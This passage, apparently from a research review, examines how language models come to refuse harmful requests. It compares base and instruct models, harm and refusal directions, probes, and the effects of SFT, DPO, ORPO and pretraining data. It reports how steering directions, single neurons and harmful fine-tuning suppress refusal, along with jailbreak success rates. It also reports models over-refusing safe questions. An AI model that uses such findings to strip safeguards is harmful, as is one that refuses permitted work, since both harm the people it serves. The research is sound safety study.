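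That is almost guaranteed for refusal, because the "base" models were already instruction-tuned and had presumably learned to refuse. The training also taught the models to refuse all requests, whether or not they were harmful. With more intensive fine-tuning, the models relied less on the stored information, so the result may not extend to full post-training. An experiment that started from a real base model would be much more relevant.

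Their experiments give a reason to use the same prompt format for base and instruct models. Much of the transferred behaviour was concentrated at a few positions, especially in the system prompt and the chat template, which were identical in every training example. If post-training ties refusal to the template, a base model given a different template has no matching positions to compare. Arditi and colleagues gave their base models the bare instruction, so their comparison has the same weakness. Ideally, researchers would run both models on identical text in several formats, since a format that suits one model may not suit the other.

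The base model must also refuse selectively, and often enough for a loss of refusal to be visible. The Olmo 2 model in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* does not meet this requirement. The base version of Qwen3.5 9B refuses often enough, but it was probably trained on many assistant dialogues, so it would not be surprising if it refused by the same mechanism as the instruct model.

LLaMA 1 7B may be the most useful choice because it refused often, even though its training data contained no ChatGPT transcripts. Prakash and colleagues have also shown that its components can be compared with Vicuna's. Researchers would first need to separate its safety refusals from its statements that it doesn't know how to help. If the components behind the safety refusals had the same function in Vicuna, that would be strong evidence that post-training can build on a mechanism learned from human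 text.

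## Whether recognising harm amounts to being able to refuse

A base model might recognise harmful requests without refusing them. On this middle position, a model learns to recognise harm in pretraining, and post-training connects that recognition to refusal. This would explain why base and instruct models can be similar internally but reply so differently. It requires that recognising harm and refusing are separable inside a model, and that the recognition exists before post-training. The evidence that they are separable is fairly good. Showing that recognition exists before post-training is harder than many studies assume, because a test for harm recognition can succeed on an untrained network.

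### Harm and refusal in instruct models

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat template's closing tokens. The model has processed the entire request by both points.

The informative cases were the model's mistakes: harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. Activations at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request the model answered still resembled the harmful requests it refused. Activations at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model answered or refused.

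Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the team needed another test to tell the directions apart. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.

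| Request | No steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harm direction changes the model's judgement of a request, while the refusal direction produces refusals without reversing that judgement. The table supports the first claim better than the second. With the refusal direction added, the model answered "No" for both requests, which is correct for the cake and wrong for the bomb. The direction may just push the model towards the word "No", in which case we learn little from the answer about how the model judged the request.

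In the comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers told a reader that the direction may elicit words of refusal rather than a decision to decline. Asking the model for a neutral answer, such as A or B, would avoid this problem.

The choice of token at which to measure harm recognition also needs care. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the last token of each request, and in 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token explained the scores along the direction.

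Still, the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, and a model can recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Zhao and colleagues tested only instruct models, so their results don't show when the models learned to recognise harm.

### What a probe can pick up

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) argued in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining and that alignment training associates those concepts with refusal. They trained probes on activations from base and chat models in five families. In both kinds of model, the probes separated malicious requests from normal ones with over 95% accuracy after the first few layers.

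Zhou and colleagues also converted activations from the middle layers into their highest-scoring words. In chat models, these were negative for malicious requests and positive for normal ones, whereas in base models they were words such as "answer" for both. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that base models lack the connection between recognising harm and refusing, which post-training supplies.

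But the malicious requests came from published test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the two groups probably differed in vocabulary and style as well as in harm. Zhou and colleagues take the probes' chance-level accuracy before the first layer as evidence against overfitting. At that stage, though, the last token's activation contains information about that token alone. Information about the other words can first reach it in the first layer, where accuracy rose to nearly 80%. A probe that had only learned to spot certain words would show the same jump.

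Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how far probes depend on such cues, using instruct models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets they were trained on, but often failed on other datasets. The accuracy of one probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.4% to 7.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, nearly all of which it labelled harmless. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, scored 84% to 100% on the original task.

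The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had scored 99.5% on the original requests, but it classified only 20.6% of the harmless versions as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless versions, accuracy rose to 96.0%, so the probe had relied heavily on how the dataset's requests were phrased. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions as malicious, such as the one about killing a Python process.

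Wang and colleagues conclude that probing captures shallow patterns more than the meaning of harm. This doesn't show that the models fail to recognise harm, because a probe learns whatever most easily separates its training examples, which may be phrasing even when the model has a real harm signal. High accuracy on unmatched datasets and failure on new datasets are therefore both weak evidence about whether a model recognises harm.

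### Harm directions across the training of Olmo 3

In 2026, Maruyama and Pace showed how serious this problem is by following harm directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B. They used 39 checkpoints, beginning with the model's random initial weights. Twenty-eight came from the main pretraining stage and seven from midtraining and long-document training. The last four were the finished base model, the SFT and DPO versions, and the final instruct model.

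They measured seven categories of harm separately: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, they took 1,000 harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset and as many harmless ones from Alpaca, and computed the difference in means at one fixed layer. They scored each direction on about 150 further harmful requests, with matching numbers of harmless ones, by its AUROC:

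AUROC = P(a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one)

A request's score is how far its activation lies along the direction. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

The AUROC on requests from the same two datasets was already very high at random initialisation. A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm or English, but it still turns different tokens into different activations, so a direction can separate the datasets by words that are more common in one than in the other. Maruyama and Pace then changed the test requests to remove these cues.

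| Test requests | AUROC at or near random initialisation |
|---|---|
| New requests from the same datasets | Very high |
| The same requests rewritten in different vocabulary | About 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories, but near the maximum for violence and privacy |
| Harmful requests against harmless versions with the same structure | Near chance |
| Harmful requests against harmless versions with new phrasing | Above chance again |

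The matched versions in the last two rows came from Wang and colleagues. The AUROC started near chance only when the structure matched. It then rose fairly steadily, as one would expect of something the model was learning. Rephrasing the harmless requests was enough to restore a high early score, so sentence structure is a cue as well as vocabulary.

Even the matched test uses different words, "bomb" and "bread", so part of the rise could come from the model learning to associate bombs with guns and poisons. That association is a step towards recognising harm, but it is less than understanding what someone is asking for.

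The AUROC for harm started near the maximum, but the AUROC of a direction separating true from false statements about cities started lower and rose during pretraining. The method therefore doesn't always produce a high starting score, and Maruyama and Pace suspect that the datasets caused the one for harm.

The directions themselves were similar from one checkpoint to the next within each of three periods (early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training). The largest shift came between the base model and SFT, and it persisted through DPO to the final model. The shift alone does not show that SFT changed what the model treats as harmful.

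However, the shift was nearly identical in every category, which suggests a general reorganisation of the model's activations. If SFT had rotated the whole activation space, the cosine similarity would fall even though the model still drew the same distinctions. Maruyama and Pace don't rule this out, and they don't know how many training steps separate the two checkpoints.

Most categories had settled at a stable distance from the general harm direction within the first few thousand steps, with violence close to it and privacy far away. During SFT, privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer. Post-training may have brought these two categories under a broader notion of harm, although they remained distinct.

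### What the directions did to refusal

Maruyama and Pace took directions from six checkpoints and used each to steer the instruct model. They tested it on an even mix of harmful and everyday requests, about 31% of which the model refused without steering. Directions from the earliest checkpoints often made its replies incoherent, and they didn't control refusal reliably even after the researchers adjusted the directions' length. From roughly 100,000 steps into pretraining, the directions began to change the refusal rate modestly and predictably. Directions from post-training checkpoints had much stronger effects, and adding even a small amount of one could raise the refusal rate sharply.

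The middle position predicts this result, since it holds that the harm direction exists before post-training and that post-training makes refusal respond to it. But the post-training directions might instead be stronger because they include the refusal direction as well as the harm direction. Harmful requests also trigger refusal in an instruct model, so a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests can capture both. Repeating the experiment with directions that pass the "Could this cause harm?" test would help to separate the two. Maruyama and Pace steered only the instruct model, so their results don't show whether the pretraining directions affect a base model's replies.

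Pushing activations towards harm could make the model refuse nearly everything, but pushing them away from harm reduced refusals only a little. Maruyama and Pace infer from this that harm is only one of the inputs to refusal.

### What it would take to say that a base model "already knows"

These results undercut the common argument that a base model has already learned what is harmful if a probe can detect harm from its activations. Unless the same probe does much worse on an untrained copy of the network, its accuracy may reflect the test set more than anything the model learned.

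The same caution applies to Arditi and colleagues' finding that harmful requests activate the chat model's refusal direction in base models too. That direction controlled refusal in the chat model, so it is more than an arbitrary probe, but some of its activity in the base model could still come from differences in wording between the harmful and harmless requests.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) provide better-controlled evidence in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied seven base models and their instruct versions, using a theory from psychology that divides morality into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They made their directions by contrasting short scenarios of moral violations with scenarios in the same format that broke only a social convention. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral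 concern, none of which had been used to make the directions.

In every base model, all five directions separated the posts to some extent, with the two groups of scores 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, using a direction to pick the right post from a pair would succeed about 55% to 69% of the time. The team measured each distance at the layer where it was largest, which slightly inflates the results.

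So base models learn moral distinctions that carry over to new text, but the effects are modest compared with the 95% and 98% that probes achieve on unmatched datasets. The posts were also comments on moral matters, not requests for help. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that units tied to refusal in some instruct models already respond to harm in the base versions of those models.

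Post-training strengthened the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B and weakened all five separations in Qwen2.5 7B. Some of the weakening may only mean that the signal moved to a different layer, because the comparison used the layer that had been best in the base model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral posts scored on the wrong side of the conventional ones in 33% of layers before post-training and in 4% afterwards. Post-training wouldn't need to change the harm detector this much if it only connected a finished one to refusal.

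### Unknown names and "I don't know"

The clearest example of post-training reusing an existing signal concerns knowledge refusals. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. These autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations on pretraining text.

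The team asked the model about players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as an invented player called Wilson Brown. This pattern held for all four kinds of name, so the features weren't just responding to basketball or film vocabulary.

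Ferrando and colleagues then used the base model's features to steer the chat model on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. The team compared these effects with those of ten random features, a control that many studies of refusal lack. The pattern was similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

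The feature also has a function besides refusal. In Gemma 2, strengthening it made later parts of the network attend less to the name, and the model retrieves facts through that attention. A base model would benefit from such a feature because it has no facts to retrieve about an unfamiliar person. Google then included refusals in Gemma's fine-tuning data to discourage invented answers, and the chat model came to use the feature to refuse.

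This shows that a model can learn to recognise something first and connect it to refusal later, but safety refusals may not work the same way. Whether a name is familiar affects what comes next in almost any text, so pretraining strongly favours a clean feature for it. Harm is more varied, as the separate directions for privacy and violence in Olmo 3 suggest.

The experiment also suggests that features for missing knowledge could produce LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals without any recognition of harm, though nobody has tested this.

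### Harm recognition after harmful fine-tuning

If recognition and refusal are separate, further training should be able to weaken one and leave the other intact. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* by fine-tuning three instruct models that write code on harmful examples. The fine-tuned models complied with 97–98% of harmful cybersecurity requests. Yet probes on their late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97, about the same as before fine-tuning.

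Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each version of each model. As they acknowledge, this shows that information about harm is still decodable, not that the original safety mechanism is unchanged. The Olmo 3 results suggest that the probes may also have been responding mostly to wording, in which case their accuracy would have stayed the same whatever happened to the model's recognition of harm. An untrained network would again be a useful baseline.

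Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harm signal. Their evidence is stronger here because steering experiments had already linked their harm direction to the model's answers about whether a request could cause harm. Some defences now build on the separation between harm and refusal. *HARC* (2026), for instance, is a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions.

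Both experiments show that a model can lose most of its refusals and still carry information about harm. Neither shows whether the model learned to recognise harm before it learned to refuse, since a model that learned both at the same time could also lose one without the other.

### Where the middle position falls short

In the earlier formula for refusal, h is how harmful the model internally represents a request to be, and g is how strongly h affects the reply. Under the strict form of the middle position, pretraining supplies h, but g stays at zero until post-training. A base model would then refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often.

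Llama 3.1 8B doesn't behave that way. The earlier estimates of g were 3.3 for its base version and 8.5 for its instruct version. By these rough figures, the link between recognising harm and refusing was already almost two fifths as strong before post-training as after it. A looser version of the claim fits better, in which pretraining supplies some recognition of harm and a weak link to refusal, and post-training makes that link much stronger. Weng and colleagues' matched comparison of base and instruct models also suggests this.

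Base models that refuse often are a bigger problem for the middle position. The base version of Qwen3.5 9B declined nearly every harmful request in the tests by Peng and colleagues, leaving post-training almost no role in connecting recognition of harm to refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports substantial refusal rates in pretrained Qwen models and suggests that their pretraining data contains examples relevant to alignment. A defender of the middle position could say that such data made the connection before post-training began. That may well be true, but the connection would then come from a kind of data rather than a stage of training, and the position would differ little from the view that pretraining teaches refusal.

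LLaMA 1's refusals need another explanation, because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. They fit the middle position if they were mostly admissions of ignorance. But if the model's harm score predicted which of a set of matched requests it declined, that would suggest that ordinary human text had already connected recognising harm to refusing.

Post-training also seems to do more than connect the recognition of harm to refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* finds that safety training makes the parameters behind harmful replies easier to separate from those behind general ability, and that they remain easier to separate when the researchers suppress refusal. The paper concludes that alignment training restructures how models encode harm. This is hard to reconcile with Herring and colleagues' proposal that post-training changes only the function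 of existing parts.

Over-refusal shows that a model can also refuse a request without recognising it as harmful. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, when a model refused harmless requests, its internal state at the end of the request still represented them as harmless. Something else must have caused those refusals, perhaps an alarming word or a general tendency to refuse. More accurate recognition of harm wouldn't fix these errors, because the model had already recognised the requests as harmless.

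## Which training stages and data give refusal its form

A base model goes through several stages of training to become an instruct model, so comparing the two can't show which stage or data changed refusal. A few studies get closer to an answer by tracking refusal across checkpoints or by training copies of one model in different ways.

### From checkpoint to checkpoint in Olmo 2

The small Olmo 2 model hardly refuses before post-training, but it has a working refusal direction by the end of SFT. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets also followed that direction through the three released checkpoints after SFT, one from DPO and two from the reinforcement learning stage. The direction stayed almost the same, so the later stages mostly preserved it. Similarly, Olmo 3's harm directions shifted most between the base model and SFT.

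The later stages did make refusal depend more on that direction. Removing it lowered refusal much less in the SFT model than in the three later ones. Du and colleagues saw a similar contrast among Llama 3.1 8B models, but those models came from different developers. The Olmo 2 checkpoints come from a single line of training, which makes it more likely that something in preference optimisation or its data makes refusal depend more on one direction.

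Labunets cautions that the checkpoints differ in objective, data and number of updates, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any stage. SFT may have seemed decisive simply because the Allen Institute put refusals into its SFT data.

### Why refusals that begin alike share a direction

One direction can control much of a model's refusal of requests about fraud, weapons and hate speech, even though these topics have little in common. Labunets traces this to the first word of the refusals used in training.

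During SFT, the model learns to predict every token of a refusal, starting with the first. In its last layer, it compares its activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and tokens whose vectors match better get higher probabilities. To make the first token of the refusal more likely, training pushes the activation in this direction:

push = w(refusal token) − Σ P(k) × w(k)

Here w(k) is the vector for token k, and P(k) is the probability the model currently assigns to it. The push is towards the token that opens the refusal and away from the tokens to which the model assigned high probability.

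Suppose a toy model has three tokens, "I", "Sure" and "That", with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). After a request about fraud, it assigns a probability of 90% to "Sure" and 10% to "I". If the training refusal begins with "I", the push is (0.9, −0.9, 0). After a request about weapons, it assigns 70% to "Sure" and 30% to "I", and a refusal that begins with "I" gives a push of (0.7, −0.7, 0). The two pushes differ in length but have the same direction, even though the topics are unrelated. If the refusal of the fraud request began with "That" instead, the push would be (−0.1, −0.9, 1), and its cosine similarity with the weapons push would fall from 1 to 0.42. The similarity would stay positive because both pushes lead away from "Sure".

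Training adjusts weights, not activations, so this push must propagate back through the earlier layers. Labunets proves that the pushes stay about as concentrated as they do so if each layer transforms all the examples in the same, fairly even way. Real models meet that condition only roughly, so the argument needs supporting measurements.

The measure of concentration is the stable rank. If the pushes for many examples form the rows of a table, then

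stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁² is the total squared length of the pushes along the direction in which they are strongest, σ₂² is the total along the next strongest direction at right angles to it, and so on. If the totals are 9 and 1, the stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.1, so the pushes lie almost along a single line. If they are 5 and 5, it is 2.

For the opening words alone, the stable rank is the number of refusals divided by the count of the most common opening. Eighty refusals that all begin with "I" have a stable rank of 1. If 40 begin with "I" and two other words open 20 each, the three openings give a stable rank of only 2. Sixteen openings used five times each would give 16. A few rare alternatives to "I'm sorry" therefore raise the stable rank only slightly.

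To test the argument, Labunets gave the finished instruct model one small training step on a single example, recorded how the activations changed, restored the weights, and repeated this for other examples. Steps towards a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards a compliant answer or random English words moved them the opposite way. Across 60 examples, the activation changes had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, close to that of the model's actual activation differences between harmful and harmless requests.

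These measurements fit the argument but don't quite confirm it. The finished model already has a refusal direction, and a small step that makes "I" more likely might simply use it. Repeating the measurement throughout SFT, beginning with the base model, would show whether such steps built the direction.

Varying the opening words of refusals gives more direct evidence. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions, paired them with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the instruct model on each version. When each copy first refused at least 60% of the questions, the copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced their refusals by less. The largest reduction at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

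This shows that the wording of refusals can affect their internal form even when the questions stay the same. But the model was small and could already refuse, and the experiment didn't test whether several directions together controlled the more varied refusals. The derivation covers only SFT and only the first token.

If the argument holds for larger models, it would help explain two earlier puzzles. A refusal direction from the Allen Institute's version of Llama 3.1 8B could have worked in Meta's because both developers' refusals opened with the same few words. The low similarity between base and instruct directions would also be less surprising, since a base model has had no concentrated training on those openings. Post-training could then give refusal a new direction without changing what the model classifies as harmful.

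### Three ways of training the same base models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Hoang Cuong Nguyen, Mark Dras and Usman Naseem trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: with plain SFT, with SFT on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and with ORPO, which combines fine-tuning with a penalty on the rejected answer. Both SFT methods used the same 16,000 everyday prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

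The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, as scored by a judge model, and how often each model refused XSTest's safe questions, as scored by phrase matching. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests. The StrongREJECT test used 60 harmful requests in seven forms, one of which was a direct question.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak: success | StrongREJECT: success | XSTest: safe questions refused |
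|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
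| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Plain SFT did worst overall. The models still complied with many harmful requests, and they refused between 36% and 62% of safe questions. Four fifths of the training prompts were everyday ones, but few everyday prompts mention killing or poison. A model could therefore do well in training by refusing any prompt that contained an alarming word, which is the behavior XSTest detects.

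Reasoning helped with both problems, most clearly in Gemma, where the success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 31.0% to 7.9% and over-refusal from 36.0% to 0.8%. In terms of the earlier formula for refusal, plain SFT seems to have raised the model's general reluctance, while training on reasons strengthened the link between actual harm and refusal. The gain was much smaller on disguised requests. In one case, the Llama model's reasoning wrongly classified a disguised request for misinformation as safe, and the model complied.

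The ORPO models refused more harmful requests than the others, but this result is the hardest to attribute to the training method. ORPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, so these models were trained on a different set of 11,179 prompts, apparently all from BeaverTails. Their training data therefore had more safety examples and perhaps no everyday ones, which could account for much of their caution. They also refused fewer safe questions than the plain SFT models, which a higher share of safety data doesn't explain. The rejected answers may have helped them distinguish harmful requests from safe ones. The reasoning condition isn't perfectly matched either, because GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, which added information that the plain replies lacked.

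The "base" Qwen in these results may already have gone through post-training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem describe Qwen3 8B as a reasoning model whose thinking mode they switched on or off for training, and base models don't normally have such a mode. Earlier post-training could also explain the model's higher refusal rate on safe questions before any further training.

Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's direction and from those of the other methods. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning. The team also recomputed each direction from resampled prompts. Versions of the same direction usually had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one another, or 0.7 to 0.8 in parts of Qwen, so the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to have produced the differences between methods. Most comparisons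 of base and instruct models lack this kind of baseline.

Labunets' argument may explain why reasoning gives a different result. In Gemma and Qwen, the models trained with reasoning opened every reply with the same marker, whether or not they went on to refuse. The first token therefore carried no information about refusal, and training put no pressure on the model to separate harmful from harmless requests at that point. After SFT and ORPO, the refusal direction peaked in the middle of the network, but after reasoning training it grew gradually through the network in Qwen and also in Llama, where only some replies showed their reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a simple test would be to measure the direction at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer.

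The team then swapped activations between runs on harmful and harmless requests to find which parts of each model affected refusal. In Llama, attention heads mattered most after plain SFT, while the blocks that process each token separately mattered more after ORPO and SFT with reasoning. In Qwen, those blocks mattered most after all three methods. In Gemma, the effect was spread fairly evenly after plain SFT and ORPO, but unevenly after SFT with reasoning. The internal form of refusal therefore depends on both the model and the training, although the rankings of individual parts in Gemma changed a lot when the team resampled the prompts.

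Nguyen, Dras and Naseem also found effects in the first layer and took them as a sign that pretraining had already built concepts of harm. That inference is weak because swapping activations so early is almost the same as swapping the words of the two requests, which would change any model's reply.

### What pretraining leaves behind

All of these experiments vary training after pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) varies the pretraining data instead. It starts with six copies of an early Olmo 2 1B checkpoint, already trained on about 49 billion tokens, and trains each on another 500 million tokens from a different source: web pages, differently filtered web pages, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and AI behaviour, or safety text. The safety text contains harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts.

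All six then received the same SFT, which included refusals, followed by the same DPO. After SFT, the six looked nearly alike. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the web copy refused 89.5% and the safety copy 88.2%, and their scores for general ability and instruction following were also within about a point of each other.

DPO then made both copies refuse less, because its preference data rewarded helpful answers and did not target safety. The team measured what each copy lost:

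erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after DPO

The web copy lost 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy 24.0, so they ended at about 57% and 64%. Before these losses, a developer would have treated the two models as interchangeable, but now they clearly differed. The table breaks down the losses and adds three comparison models. One went straight from the early checkpoint to SFT, and the other two were trained on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders.

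| Last pretraining data | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Web | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| Safety | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Safety, then filtered web | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| Filtered web, then safety | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |

The models in the last two rows saw the same text in different orders, and safety text protected refusal only when it came last. Order can matter within post-training too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports that teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals damaged a model's general ability and factual answers, while the opposite order preserved both.

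The protection also appeared when reinforcement learning trained both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy. A second model, Pythia 1B, showed the same contrast under DPO.

Lu and colleagues found no mechanism for the difference between the copies, which so far shows up only in the effects of further training. Imitation of refusal phrases is unlikely to explain it, since the text about norms contained more such phrases and gave no consistent protection. DPO moved the weights of both copies by almost the same relative amount, so the safety copy didn't simply change less. Activity along the refusal direction didn't clearly separate the copies either.

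The special role of safety text is less certain than its comparison with web text suggests, because the copy trained on synthetic educational text ended with a refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety copy's. The six copies were also nearly alike after SFT, but not identical. With three runs per copy, the differences among them gave an F statistic of 3.3, just past the usual threshold for significance. This doesn't weaken the main comparison, since the safety copy started slightly below the web copy.

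The safety copy also kept some unwarranted refusals. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, it kept 13.5 points more refusal than the web copy on safe or borderline prompts, and 11.3 points more on toxic ones. So its final pretraining data seem to have preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognize harm. The harmfulness of the two copies' replies, as scored by a classifier, differed at most weakly.

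The effect may be small at normal training scale. When the team added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens of pretraining, the safety copy's overall advantage fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, and after 4 trillion tokens it was about 0.5. The proportion of new text seems to matter more than the amount, because adding less text at the early checkpoint also weakened the effect. Olmo 3's midtraining uses 100 billion tokens, about 1.7% of its pretraining, so a final stage can be a large enough proportion. It is unknown whether proportion works the same way at that scale.

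In this experiment, SFT taught every copy of the model to refuse, which is consistent with the view that post-training creates refusal. But pretraining partly determined how many of those refusals survived later training, an effect that comparing refusal rates after SFT would not have revealed. The same training stage can also have different effects. The released DPO version of Olmo 2 1B refused nearly all harmful requests, but in this experiment DPO on different data removed between a quarter and two fifths of the refusals that SFT had taught.

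### Learning to refuse from replies alone

In ordinary SFT, the training data shows which requests get refusals. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) removes that information through response tuning, which trains a base model on replies without the requests that prompted them. The data still shows what an assistant's replies look like, but not which request each reply answers.

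Response tuning on Alpaca's replies was enough to turn Llama 3.1 8B into a working assistant. People rated 97% of its answers as acceptable, compared with 99% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 5% for the base model. The ability to match an answer to a question must therefore have come mostly from pretraining.

The team then mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary replies. The clearest test uses replies from Dolly, a dataset written by people, because replies from another language model may already include refusals. The table shows the share of XSTest's unsafe and safe questions that each model refused. For the last column, the training data also included the requests.

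| Base model | Replies only, no refusals added: unsafe / safe | Replies only, 500 refusals: unsafe / safe | With requests, 500 refusals: unsafe / safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 19% / 8% | 79% / 31% | 85% / 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13% / 11% | 76% / 18% | 93% / 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% / 2% | 57% / 7% | 86% / 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% / 12% | 81% / 22% | 94% / 19% |

In Gemma 2 9B, selectivity rose from 2 points to 58, although the training examples contained no harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B was already fairly selective, at 37 points, before the team added any refusals. Including harmful requests in the training examples still raised selectivity in every model, to between 69 and 79 points.

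Other combinations worked less well. Over four sets of harmful requests, Mistral's average refusal rate rose only from 18% to 39% with 500 refusals mixed into Dolly's replies. With replies from LIMA, a small curated dataset, it reached 60% after 100 refusals but only 41% after 500, and Gemma 2 2B hardly changed. An and colleagues rightly describe the gap between the methods as noticeable in the smaller Gemma model, but size isn't the only factor, since Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, also had weak results.

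The result is weaker evidence than it looks that base models can already tell which requests to refuse, because the refusals included their reasons. One, for example, was a refusal to help with "violent or harmful actions towards animals". A base model that has learned to continue text coherently will put that reply after a request to hurt an animal because it recognises that the two share a subject, even if it has no prior tendency to refuse.

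Training a model on refusals that give no reason, such as "I can't help with that", would be a better test. If the model still refused mainly harmful requests, the association between harm and refusing would have to come from pretraining. A model that refused at random would have learned only that assistants sometimes decline.

### Already there, or easy to learn?

If pretraining already gives a model some ability to recognize harm, a few hundred examples only have to connect that ability to a kind of reply the model can already write. The model could learn this connection quickly even if it were entirely new. The small amount of training therefore doesn't by itself show that post-training only brings out something the base model already had, though it is often the main argument for that view.

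The number of examples needed to teach a model a behaviour doesn't by itself show whether the behaviour was already latent. In Labunets' experiment, training on forty harmless chemistry questions was enough to make a model refuse most of them, but that is not good evidence that the model was already inclined to refuse chemistry homework. The comparison with a base model is imperfect, because this model had already learned to refuse other things.

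In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers suppressed refusal in a model and then fine-tuned it on ordinary instruction data. Much of the refusal came back, although they estimate that only about 0.1% of the data were refusals. The model had learned to refuse before the suppression, so very fast recovery would be expected if the behaviour was still partly present. Reinforcement learning on a different dataset, with no refusal examples, left refusal suppressed, but the two methods can't be compared fairly because the data differed.

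Comparing the speed of learning against a control could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could teach one copy of a base model to refuse harmful requests and another to refuse requests about gardening, using the same number of refusals with the same wording. They would need a base model without assistant transcripts in its pretraining data and a test of how well each copy generalized to new requests. If both copies learned equally fast, the small amount of data that safety training needs would reflect how easily language models learn any rule about when to decline. If the copy trained to refuse harmful requests learned much faster, pretraining would have made that rule easier to learn.

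## How much refusal changes with context

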